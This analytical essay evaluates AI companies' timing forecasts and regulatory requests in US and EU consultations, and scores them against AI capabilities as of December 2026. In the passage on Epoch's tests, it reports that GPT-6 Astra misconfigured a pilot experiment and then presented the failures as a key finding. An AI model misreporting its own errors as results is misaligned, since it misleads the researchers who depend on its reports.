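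Google's suggestion about capabilities is better because it does not require predicting the size of future training runs. The AI Act already does something similar by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

Google's other requests on the AI Act did not depend on the pace of AI progress:

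- at least six months between the final code on transparency and the start of the duties it explains, such as labelling AI-generated content;
- copyright duties only for activities that EU copyright law governs, which would exclude much of the training done abroad;
- earlier guidelines on high-risk systems, or a deferred deadline;
- acceptance of developers' own documented judgements, made in good faith, that a system is not high-risk;
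- permission to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system or general-purpose model.

Google had a good argument for more time, because the Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, about two weeks before developers had to comply with the rules.

### Meta's case for removing the rules

Meta (2025) wanted the Commission to pause the whole AI Act and delete its chapter on general-purpose models. It wrote that detailed rules made in advance could not keep up with the "relentless pace" of progress, and that technical thresholds might be obsolete almost immediately. Meta wanted the EU to regulate how people use AI, and to rely where possible on existing privacy, consumer protection and product safety laws.

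Meta's best example was DeepSeek's R1. A standard estimate, based on the model size and amount of training data DeepSeek reported, is that training R1's underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is a third of the EU threshold, so a capable model can fall below it. Meta's other example, Stanford's S1, is a much weaker example. Researchers made S1 by giving an existing Chinese model a small amount of extra training, so its low cost excludes most of the computing used to create it.

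Meta also objected that developers cannot count calculations precisely, and noted that the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. An error of that size matters for a model close to the threshold but not for one trained with ten times as much computing power. Meta was right that a huge model trained only to translate might be harmless, but the AI Act lets developers argue for an exemption in such cases.

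These problems are a stronger reason to improve the criteria for choosing which models to regulate than to have no rules for models. Meta wrote that capabilities "emerge unpredictably" during development, which is also a reason to test a model before releasing it. It added that the systemic risks behind the rules had not materialised. But the rules are meant to prevent future harm, and Meta did not forecast what models would be able to do in the next few years.

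Meta's concern about cost is more persuasive. The company estimated that the record-keeping and security measures could cost millions of euros per model, and pointed out that researchers had not agreed on standard tests for systemic risk. A developer can spend a lot on documents that don't make its model safer. The Code addressed part of this problem by describing what a risk assessment should include, but Meta had refused to sign it.

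### AI adoption and computing power

The Apply AI Strategy consultation was about getting businesses and public services to use more AI. It also covered problems in carrying out the AI Act, and the AI Office planned separate meetings with industry representatives, according to the European Commission (2025). Companies could use these meetings to make recommendations that never appeared in a written response. Euronews (2025) counted a total of 718 responses to this consultation and two others, on data policy and cybersecurity.

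OpenAI also published proposals outside the consultations while the Commission was preparing its policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Hacktivate AI" report urges Europe to cut red tape* (2025) describes 20 ideas from a workshop in Brussels, including training accounts, vouchers and tax incentives to encourage adoption. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a policy paper about closing Europe's "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI can do and how people use it. Mistral AI published a playbook on talent, regulation and investment, also outside the consultations.

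The consultation on the Cloud and AI Development Act was better suited to a forecast, because the Commission wanted to know how much computing capacity Europe would need. *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) examined what current and projected AI capabilities might mean for the EU. Google commented on the planned law only in its Omnibus paper, where it asked for simpler rules, better electricity grids and no new minimum performance standards. It did not forecast AI capabilities there, although a developer should know more than a think tank about how much computing power its next models will need.

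### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025, five weeks after the call for evidence closed. It aimed to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for smaller ones by 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The proposal met some of the companies' requests:

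| Request | Company | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 | Google | No change |
| Delete the rules on general-purpose models | Meta | No change |
| Delay the high-risk duties | Meta, and Google as an alternative to earlier guidelines | Delay of up to 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products |
| Allow six months to prepare for transparency duties | Google | Six more months to mark AI-generated content, but only for systems already on sale |
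| Allow sensitive data for correcting bias in more systems | Google | Permission, with safeguards |
| Reduce the number of authorities involved | Meta | More direct supervision by the AI Office |
| Limit the reach of copyright duties | Google, Meta | No change |

The Commission did not take up either of the two requests that relied most on the speed of AI progress. The justification for delaying the high-risk duties was instead that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed to comply.

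Parliament and the member states then negotiated the text. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted in April that they had to move quickly, because the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August. The amendment took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

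If Anthropic's earliest date is right, powerful AI could arrive before employers and their suppliers have to follow the high-risk rules. The delay to those rules did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

The postponement is weak evidence that Meta or Google influenced the law. Meta listed Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia among the governments that wanted simpler AI rules, and many European chief executives had called for a pause. The permission to use sensitive data to counter bias more closely matches a specific Google request, but Google may not have been the only one to ask for it.

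### The Digital Fitness Check in 2026

The Commission followed the Omnibus with a wider review of its digital laws. In its response of 11 March, Meta (2026) wrote that the Omnibus proposals fell far short of what businesses needed. Meta wanted the Commission to stop introducing digital laws until it had reformed the existing ones. It also wanted the Commission to give regulators a binding duty to promote innovation and growth, based partly on the British model.

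Meta also made the new argument that AI agents were making software much cheaper to write while the cost of complying with regulation stayed the same. In its example, an app costs €50 to build and €500 to make compliant, so compliance is 91% of the total. If the same app had cost €20,000 to build, compliance would have been about 2%.

This argument is based on what AI agents can already do, not on a forecast, and the problem would grow as agents improved. But Meta did not show that a typical small app faces a €500 compliance bill. Cheap software can also do as much harm as expensive software, and if AI lets people produce far more of it, regulators may have more to check. Meta also suggested a deadline for Europe, quoting RAND Europe's view that the window for becoming competitive in AI was "a matter of years, not decades".

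## How the forecasts stand in December 2026

The period in which Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge" has begun, and it ends in thirteen months. In early December 2026, no public model met the whole of Anthropic's four-part definition, though the best ones met some of it:

| Part of the definition | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | Partly met | Weak planning and interpretation of experiments |
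| Use of every digital interface | Met | Mistakes are still common |
| Independent work for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Poor judgement on open-ended tasks |
| Control of physical equipment | Partly met | Little direct evidence |

### Nobel-level ability in most disciplines

The best evidence of a laureate's kind of ability comes from physics and mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also took 30 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this required precision more than discovery. The physics problems are better evidence because nobody had solved them before.

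In biology, OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins that would attach to chosen targets. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that a laboratory made and tested 322 of these proteins, and 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets. That is useful research, but a Nobel-winning biologist also has to work out which targets matter and what the results mean.

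Models are weaker at that side of science. The research group Epoch AI tested several on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra gave those models too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A laureate might make the same mistake, but would probably notice it before announcing a result.

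Ethan Mollick, a business professor, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because its abilities are so uneven. The model probably already passes Anthropic's test in mathematics and theoretical physics. But the filing requires "most disciplines" and names biology and engineering among them, and the case for those two is still incomplete.

### Use of every digital interface

GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software by looking at the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

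AI models do much worse when a paying client has to accept the finished work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. Fable 5, an older Anthropic model, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.

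This part of the definition is still met, because Anthropic's filing requires only that a system can use the same tools as a person, not that it uses them well. A model that can use animation software meets the requirement even if the animation it produces is bad. This part would not be met under the stricter definition in Amodei's essay, which requires a system to do remote work better than the most capable people.

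### Independent work for hours, days or weeks

The Fermat proof shows that a model can stay on one task for more than a day. Models can also finish some programming jobs that would take a person weeks, according to 4o4-ai's *MirrorCode evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks*, which covers a joint project of Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR. Those weeks are the time a person would need, though, and a model might do the same job in an afternoon. Anthropic's definition concerns how long a system can reason independently, so the MirrorCode result can't substitute for evidence like the Fermat proof.

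The definition also compares the system to "a highly capable employee", and Epoch's tests are the closest match to that. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and marked their work by the standards it applies to staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

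A score of 65% does not mean that models are about two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff. Hong and colleagues pointed out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

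Newer models have not changed the overall result. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that neither those two models nor four others met Epoch's employee standard. However, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Powerful AI is supposed to do harder work than Epoch's, so the failures are strong evidence against a verdict of "met", even though a model that fails at Epoch's specialised research could still succeed as, say, an insurance clerk.

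### Control of physical equipment

This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because under Anthropic's wording a powerful AI system only has to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools "through digital connections". A model that can use a mouse and keyboard can probably operate an instrument that runs from an ordinary computer program.

Physical work also goes wrong in ways that may not show on a screen, such as a blocked tube or a part that has slipped. GPT-6 Astra misread a failed setup even in an experiment run entirely on computers, and it would have many more chances to do so in a laboratory. OpenAI's protein result doesn't settle whether AI can do this work, because designing a protein is a different skill from running the machines that make it.

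"Partly met" is the least certain of the four verdicts because it is based on what models can do with software rather than on a broad test of them with robots or instruments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Whether models can fill these gaps by the end of 2027 depends on how fast they improve. The best evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous and autonomous abilities.

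METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

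They estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower number: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

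At 1.9 times the old pace, the 13 months left in Anthropic's window would bring about as much progress as two years did before. At 1.1 times, they would bring 14 months' worth, and at 2.9 times, just over three years' worth. The forecast therefore remains quite plausible, but the estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or a model can grade. The parts of the definition not yet met mostly involve messier work, and METR was unsure how far its findings applied to that.

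METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster pace, and guessed that AI's own help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. If better models speed up AI research, progress could be faster in 2027 than in 2026.

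AI is not yet doing the most important research by itself. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR reported that models could not make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This is further evidence against rating the forecast about independent work as "met", and it comes from inside Anthropic, which made the forecast.

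Outsiders can't check METR's central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment, and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

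In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

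### How other forecasters did

People who follow AI closely had expected slower progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz considered the new estimate several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

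In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal research data. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and would plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year, which is just within Anthropic's window. But the projection assumes that the trend will continue, and automating AI research would not by itself produce a system that matches a Nobel-level biologist or one that can run a factory.

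AI may also be further along than public models show, because developers keep stronger models for internal use. Anthropic wrote in its filing that powerful AI could "emerge", which could happen without a public release. A system could meet the definition months before anyone outside the company knew.

### Electricity and economic effects

Anthropic also projected that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. That could mean by the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away, or by the end of that year. The projection looks likely to be wrong on either reading, because Anthropic lowered its estimate for 2027 to two gigawatts in July 2025.

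Anthropic proposed 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 as a national target, but the White House never adopted it. A shortfall would therefore be weak evidence about Anthropic's skill at forecasting. In the filing, Anthropic also predicted that the country would need "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, or by March 2028. That prediction concerns what developers would need to stay competitive, which is harder to measure than what they build.

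The economic forecast has been more accurate. Anthropic expected 2025 to "likely mark the beginning" of more visible, large-scale economic effects. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

AI companies' revenue doesn't measure how much more their customers produce. Todd thought the value to customers was probably higher than the price, because competition from open models keeps prices down. Hong and colleagues were more cautious, observing that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores. They suggested that when work meets 65% of the criteria, a person still has to check and repair it, which uses up much of the time saved. The forecast was right about AI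 companies' sales but only partly right about the wider economy.

### OpenAI's predictions on prices, benchmarks and science

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, the cost would have fallen about 56-fold in the 21 months since, and a task that cost $100 then would cost about $1.80 now.

The prices of today's best models aren't a good test of this claim, because these models are far more capable than those of early 2025. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which Mowshowitz described as considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. A better model at a lower price fits OpenAI's claim that costs are falling, but doesn't establish how fast. A proper test would find the cheapest current model that matches the best one of March 2025, then compare the full cost of finishing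 the same tasks rather than the price per token, since a newer model may use many more tokens on each task.

Recent results support OpenAI's claim that computers now typically beat people within one to two years of a benchmark's introduction. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. On the Remote Labor Index, the best result rose from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months. Another sixfold rise would take it close to 100%, though the remaining projects are presumably the hardest.

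But a benchmark may be short-lived because it is poor. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Hong and colleagues added that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

In its December 2025 science letter, OpenAI expected models to speed up research in 2026, and the protein designs and the physics problems largely support this. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment showed that models still needed supervision, but OpenAI had expected them to work alongside scientists.

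### Which claims can be scored

Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of powerful AI by January 2029 would score 0.04 if it arrived by then and 0.64 if it did not.

The scoring formula needs a probability, a defined event and a deadline. OpenAI's statement that the American sector "approaches" AGI gives none of these, and neither does Google's phrase "progress toward" AGI. Neither claim can therefore be scored as right or wrong, despite the rapid progress of 2026, and the same would have been true after a bad year.

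Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" is better because it includes a definition and a date, but it can hardly be proved wrong either. It gives only an earliest date, so a later arrival would not contradict it. Only an arrival before late 2026 clearly would have, and that did not happen.

The company's firmer statements are more likely to prove wrong. In its web summary, it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", which leaves only a few months for models to improve at judgement, experiments and physical work. That looks unlikely on the public evidence, though METR's findings make it less far-fetched than it would have seemed a year ago. The filing's claim that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" will be false if it has not been built by 20 January 2029.

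## What the submissions share, where they differ and what the dates add

Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to have told a government consultation when it expected AI at roughly the level of AGI to arrive, and it did so in one filing. The table compares that filing with the other main submissions. A dash means the submission contained no forecast to assess.

| Company | Consultation | What is to arrive | Date | Firmness | Evidence offered | Main recommendation |
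|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | NTIA, 2023 | No forecast | None | – | – | Register and test the largest training runs |
| OpenAI | NTIA, 2023 | No forecast | None | – | – | License future frontier models |
| OpenAI | House of Lords, 2023 | "Significantly more capable" models | "Near-future" | "Will" | Features of existing products | Independent safety testing |
| OpenAI | UK copyright, February 2025 | AGI, defined but not forecast | None | – | – | A broad exception for data mining |
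| Anthropic | AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Powerful AI | As soon as late 2026 or 2027, and by January 2029 | "Could" for the first date, "will" for the second | "Current research trajectories" and its chief executive's essay | Federal testing, tighter chip controls, 50 gigawatts of power |
| OpenAI | AI Action Plan, March 2025 | AGI | None | "Approaches" | Three scaling principles | Preemption in return for voluntary testing |
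| Google | AI Action Plan, March 2025 | "Progress toward" AGI | None | Barely a claim | A general reference to rapid advances | Testing by a developer's home government |
| Cohere | AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Nothing, since AGI is "theoretical" | None | – | Converging benchmark scores | Government use of practical AI |
| Meta | AI Action Plan, March 2025 | No forecast reported | None | – | – | Support for open models |
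| Google | EU Digital Omnibus, October 2025 | No forecast | None | – | – | A higher computing threshold |
| Meta | EU Digital Omnibus, October 2025 | No forecast | None | – | – | A pause to the AI Act |
| OpenAI | OSTP, October 2025 | No forecast of AGI | None | – | – | 100 gigawatts of new power a year |
| OpenAI | OSTP, December 2025 | AI that speeds up research | 2026 | Expected | Laboratory and mathematics examples | Access to AI for researchers |

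### Where the dates appear

The only date for AGI-level AI is in Anthropic's US filing. This may reflect a difference between companies rather than between the United States and Europe, because no Anthropic response to a UK or EU consultation was found. Google made submissions in the US, the UK and the EU and gave no date for AGI in any of them.

OpenAI offers the fairest comparison across governments because it wrote to the British and American governments within sixteen days of each other, and it gave neither a date for AGI.

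Asking for a forecast also doesn't seem to make companies much more likely to give a date for AGI. The House of Lords asked about the next three years and received no date. Anthropic gave one to the White House, which hadn't asked for a forecast. The subject of a consultation may still slightly influence what companies write. By autumn 2025, OSTP (2025) was asking for suggestions for regulatory reform "necessary to promote AI innovation and adoption", and OpenAI's October letter was mostly about power, permits and federal rules.

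OpenAI's and Google's filings were more cautious than their leaders, who had given journalists rough dates. Anthropic is harder to classify because its filing was more hedged about 2026–2027 than Amodei's January 2025 essay but left less room for AGI arriving late than his October 2024 essay.

Nor were formal documents always more careful than websites: Anthropic's web summary was firmer than its filing, but OpenAI's was vaguer.

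None of the companies offered much evidence on timing, though they documented other claims well enough. OpenAI footnoted its figures on parents and students, but attributed its three scaling principles only to "our work at OpenAI". Google put five footnotes in one paragraph about patents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited any of the surveys of AI researchers' forecasts that were available by then.

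### Three recommendations with the date changed

A recommendation that makes sense only if powerful AI is near depends on the forecast, but the forecast mostly adds urgency to a recommendation that makes equal sense at any date.

| Recommendation | Powerful AI in 2027 | Powerful AI in 2037 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Late for training the systems, useful for running them | Justified only if ordinary AI needs the power | Justified only if ordinary AI needs the power |
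| Government testing of models | Urgent | Sensible, with time to improve the tests | Sensible while models can help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Preemption of state laws | Risky unless a federal rule is ready | Can wait for evidence from the states | An ordinary dispute about one rule or fifty |

Anthropic based its fifty-gigawatt target on the growth of training runs, not on the arrival of powerful AI. Training runs could keep growing for years without producing powerful AI, or they could stop growing while better methods produced it.

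Anthropic's target was very ambitious. The United States added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, according to OpenAI's October letter. At that pace it would have added about 144 gigawatts between Anthropic's filing and the end of 2027, and AI would have needed about a third of that. Google cited a projection that worldwide demand from AI data centres would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts in two years, or nearly 20 a year, while Anthropic wanted almost 18 a year in the United States alone.

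If powerful AI arrived early in 2027, many of the new plants would open too late to help train it, though developers would want them for running large numbers of copies. If it arrived in 2037 or never, demand for ordinary AI would have to justify the target. It might, but a yearly target that officials could revise would be safer than a single deadline. If demand for AI falls short, a plant connected to the grid can serve other customers, while one built beside a remote data centre may not find any.

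**Government testing.** This recommendation depends least on a predicted date. Anthropic supported it partly by citing early signs of biological weapons risk in models that already existed. Models could become dangerous in this way long before they matched Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, or without ever doing so.

A near date mainly affects how fast the government has to act. OpenAI noted that a company can wait a year or longer for clearance to do classified work. A testing programme that applied for clearance in mid-2025 might have received it only months before Anthropic's earliest date. If powerful AI arrived in 2037, officials could spend years finding out which tests predict real harm before making any compulsory. If models had stopped improving in March 2025, a single thorough round of tests might have been nearly enough.

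If the predicted date is wrong, preparing too early also does less harm than preparing too late. A testing office that opens ten years early spends some money on salaries and computing time, but one that opens too late can't recover the time it missed.

OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, but Anthropic didn't. Their main reason was that differing state laws would burden American developers, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But a near date makes it much more important to know what would replace those laws. If powerful AI came in 2027, companies in OpenAI's proposed voluntary partnership might have built it without any binding rules on the security of frontier models.

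A supporter could answer that because the date is near, fifty legislatures shouldn't improvise, especially when federal agencies hold the classified intelligence. That is a good argument for federal rules, but a poor one for removing state rules before federal ones exist. In October, OpenAI described national standards for frontier models as "still nascent" and said federal regulation shouldn't outpace them.

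If powerful AI arrived in 2037, Congress could see how several state laws worked and copy the best. If it never arrived, state laws against catastrophic risks from frontier models might have little to prevent, so overriding them would save companies some money and do the public little harm.

In its October letter, OpenAI asked for any new federal AI regulation to include periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless somebody renews it. This is a better way to handle uncertainty about timing, because it would work whichever date turned out to be right.

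### Why a company might include a forecast

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic believes its own claim. Its leaders had said similar things elsewhere. VandeHei and Allen later reported that the company had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. These delays are better evidence of sincerity than another essay would be, because Anthropic gave something up. But they came more than eighteen months after the filing and show only that Anthropic was worried by then.

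The submission from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) also gives this explanation some support. The advocacy group told OSTP in March 2025 that companies might spend over a trillion dollars in the next four years on more powerful systems, "possibly including" AGI. ARI was promoting policies but had no model to promote, since it doesn't develop AI. Its wording was also weaker than Anthropic's.

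In September 2026, the Associated Press examined commercial interest as an explanation, in a report carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Both companies were warning that their models were dangerous just as they needed new capital before listing on the stock market. Some investors will take a warning that a product is dangerously powerful mainly as a claim that it is powerful.

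The 2025 filing was also partly promotional. Anthropic called itself one of the ten most valuable private companies in the country and described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the most capable AI system on the market by many benchmarks. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in impressing investors, and it gave OSTP no date, so that interest alone can't explain why only Anthropic included a forecast.

Both companies replied to the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. The record partly supports this, since Anthropic proposed registration and testing in 2023 but asked for much less in March 2025. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Neither reply rules out a commercial motive,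 because a company can profit from a warning it believes.

A third possibility is that Anthropic adapted its forecast to the reader. Platformer said the company had put its concerns about AI risk in the language of national security, and compared the filing to a pill that a dog owner hides in peanut butter. This explains the wording quite well, including the use of a presidential term as the deadline. It doesn't explain why Anthropic gave a date, because OpenAI and Google were writing to the same officials and didn't give one.

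### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspects that the warnings are meant to shape the rules. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called Amodei's November 2026 plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and embedded evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but businesses that build small custom models can't. ABC News reported that he had earlier dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

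If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would owe twice its revenue. The large developer might welcome a rule it dislikes, because the rule hurts smaller competitors more.

The argument is strong only if the rules also cover small models. Anthropic's 2023 proposal applied only to very large training runs, and in 2024 OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models. But safety advocates also worry about small models, as VandeHei and Allen noted, particularly ones that people can download and modify. Exempting small models would answer Sacks's point about costs but leave some of the danger, and including them would make his point much harder to answer.

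Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market data firm PitchBook, described a form of capture that doesn't require rules. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the Associated Press report, he argued that the largest companies were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and chipmakers. Smaller rivals would then struggle to get money and computing power.

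Sacks's and Rolfes's arguments were about 2026 and fit the Action Plan filings less well. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests only if evidence showed critical national security risks. OpenAI and Google mostly wanted fewer rules, so if they were trying to shape regulation, it was to avoid it. The closest any filing came to seeking protection from competitors was OpenAI's suggestion that a highly ranked model could help a company win faster approval to sell to the government.

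Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, and gave military use as her example. Her criticism applies to the filings. In March 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI asked the government to speed up military adoption, and OpenAI also proposed custom models for geospatial intelligence and classified nuclear work. Neither company asked for limits on using AI to kill people.

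These explanations can all be partly true. Most plausibly, Anthropic sincerely believed its date and expressed it in wording that suited the administration. The forecast also benefited Anthropic commercially, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic made the forecast for that reason.

### The University of Washington study

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington tested a related suspicion, that AI companies were using public comments for "information capture", in which an industry gains control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anybody else can match or check. If they were, their comments should contain unusually large amounts of evidence.

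The researchers carried out the study in four main steps:

1. They searched the Federal Register for notices about AI and kept 40, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report.
2. They gathered 13,698 comments, then removed short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and unsuitable files, which left 2,664.
3. They used a language model to find the citations. On about a hundred comments that people had marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type.
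4. They compared kinds of commenter at equal length, allowing for differences between organisations and between consultations.

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while comments of the same length had nearly ten if they came from a university and about nine if they came from a civil society group. Only private individuals cited less than businesses. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, and cited research articles 83% less often. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so some companies may be leaving the detailed arguments to their trade associations.

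Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. They added that industry has large advantages elsewhere, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also found that 38 commenters, about 5% of the total, produced 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, so the risk of capture may come from particular organisations that keep citing themselves, whatever their sector.

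A comment with few citations could still give a frontier developer considerable influence, which counting citations can miss. Frontier developers know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can observe. An official can check a footnote to a published article, but has to trust or ignore a company's unsupported statement about what its next model will do.

The study can't show whether companies support their forecasts less well than their other claims, because the researchers didn't identify forecasts or examine what each citation was for. OpenAI's statement that the American sector "approaches" AGI has no footnote, so it wouldn't appear in the data. The sentence after Anthropic's date has a footnote to Amodei's essay, which the method would probably count as a citation even though the essay doesn't support the date.

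The study also cannot establish motives, because a company may give a sincere forecast without a source, or cite good sources for a forecast that happens to suit it. A study of forecasts would have to record every statement about timing, with its date and source, and then compare developers with groups that do not sell models, such as ARI.
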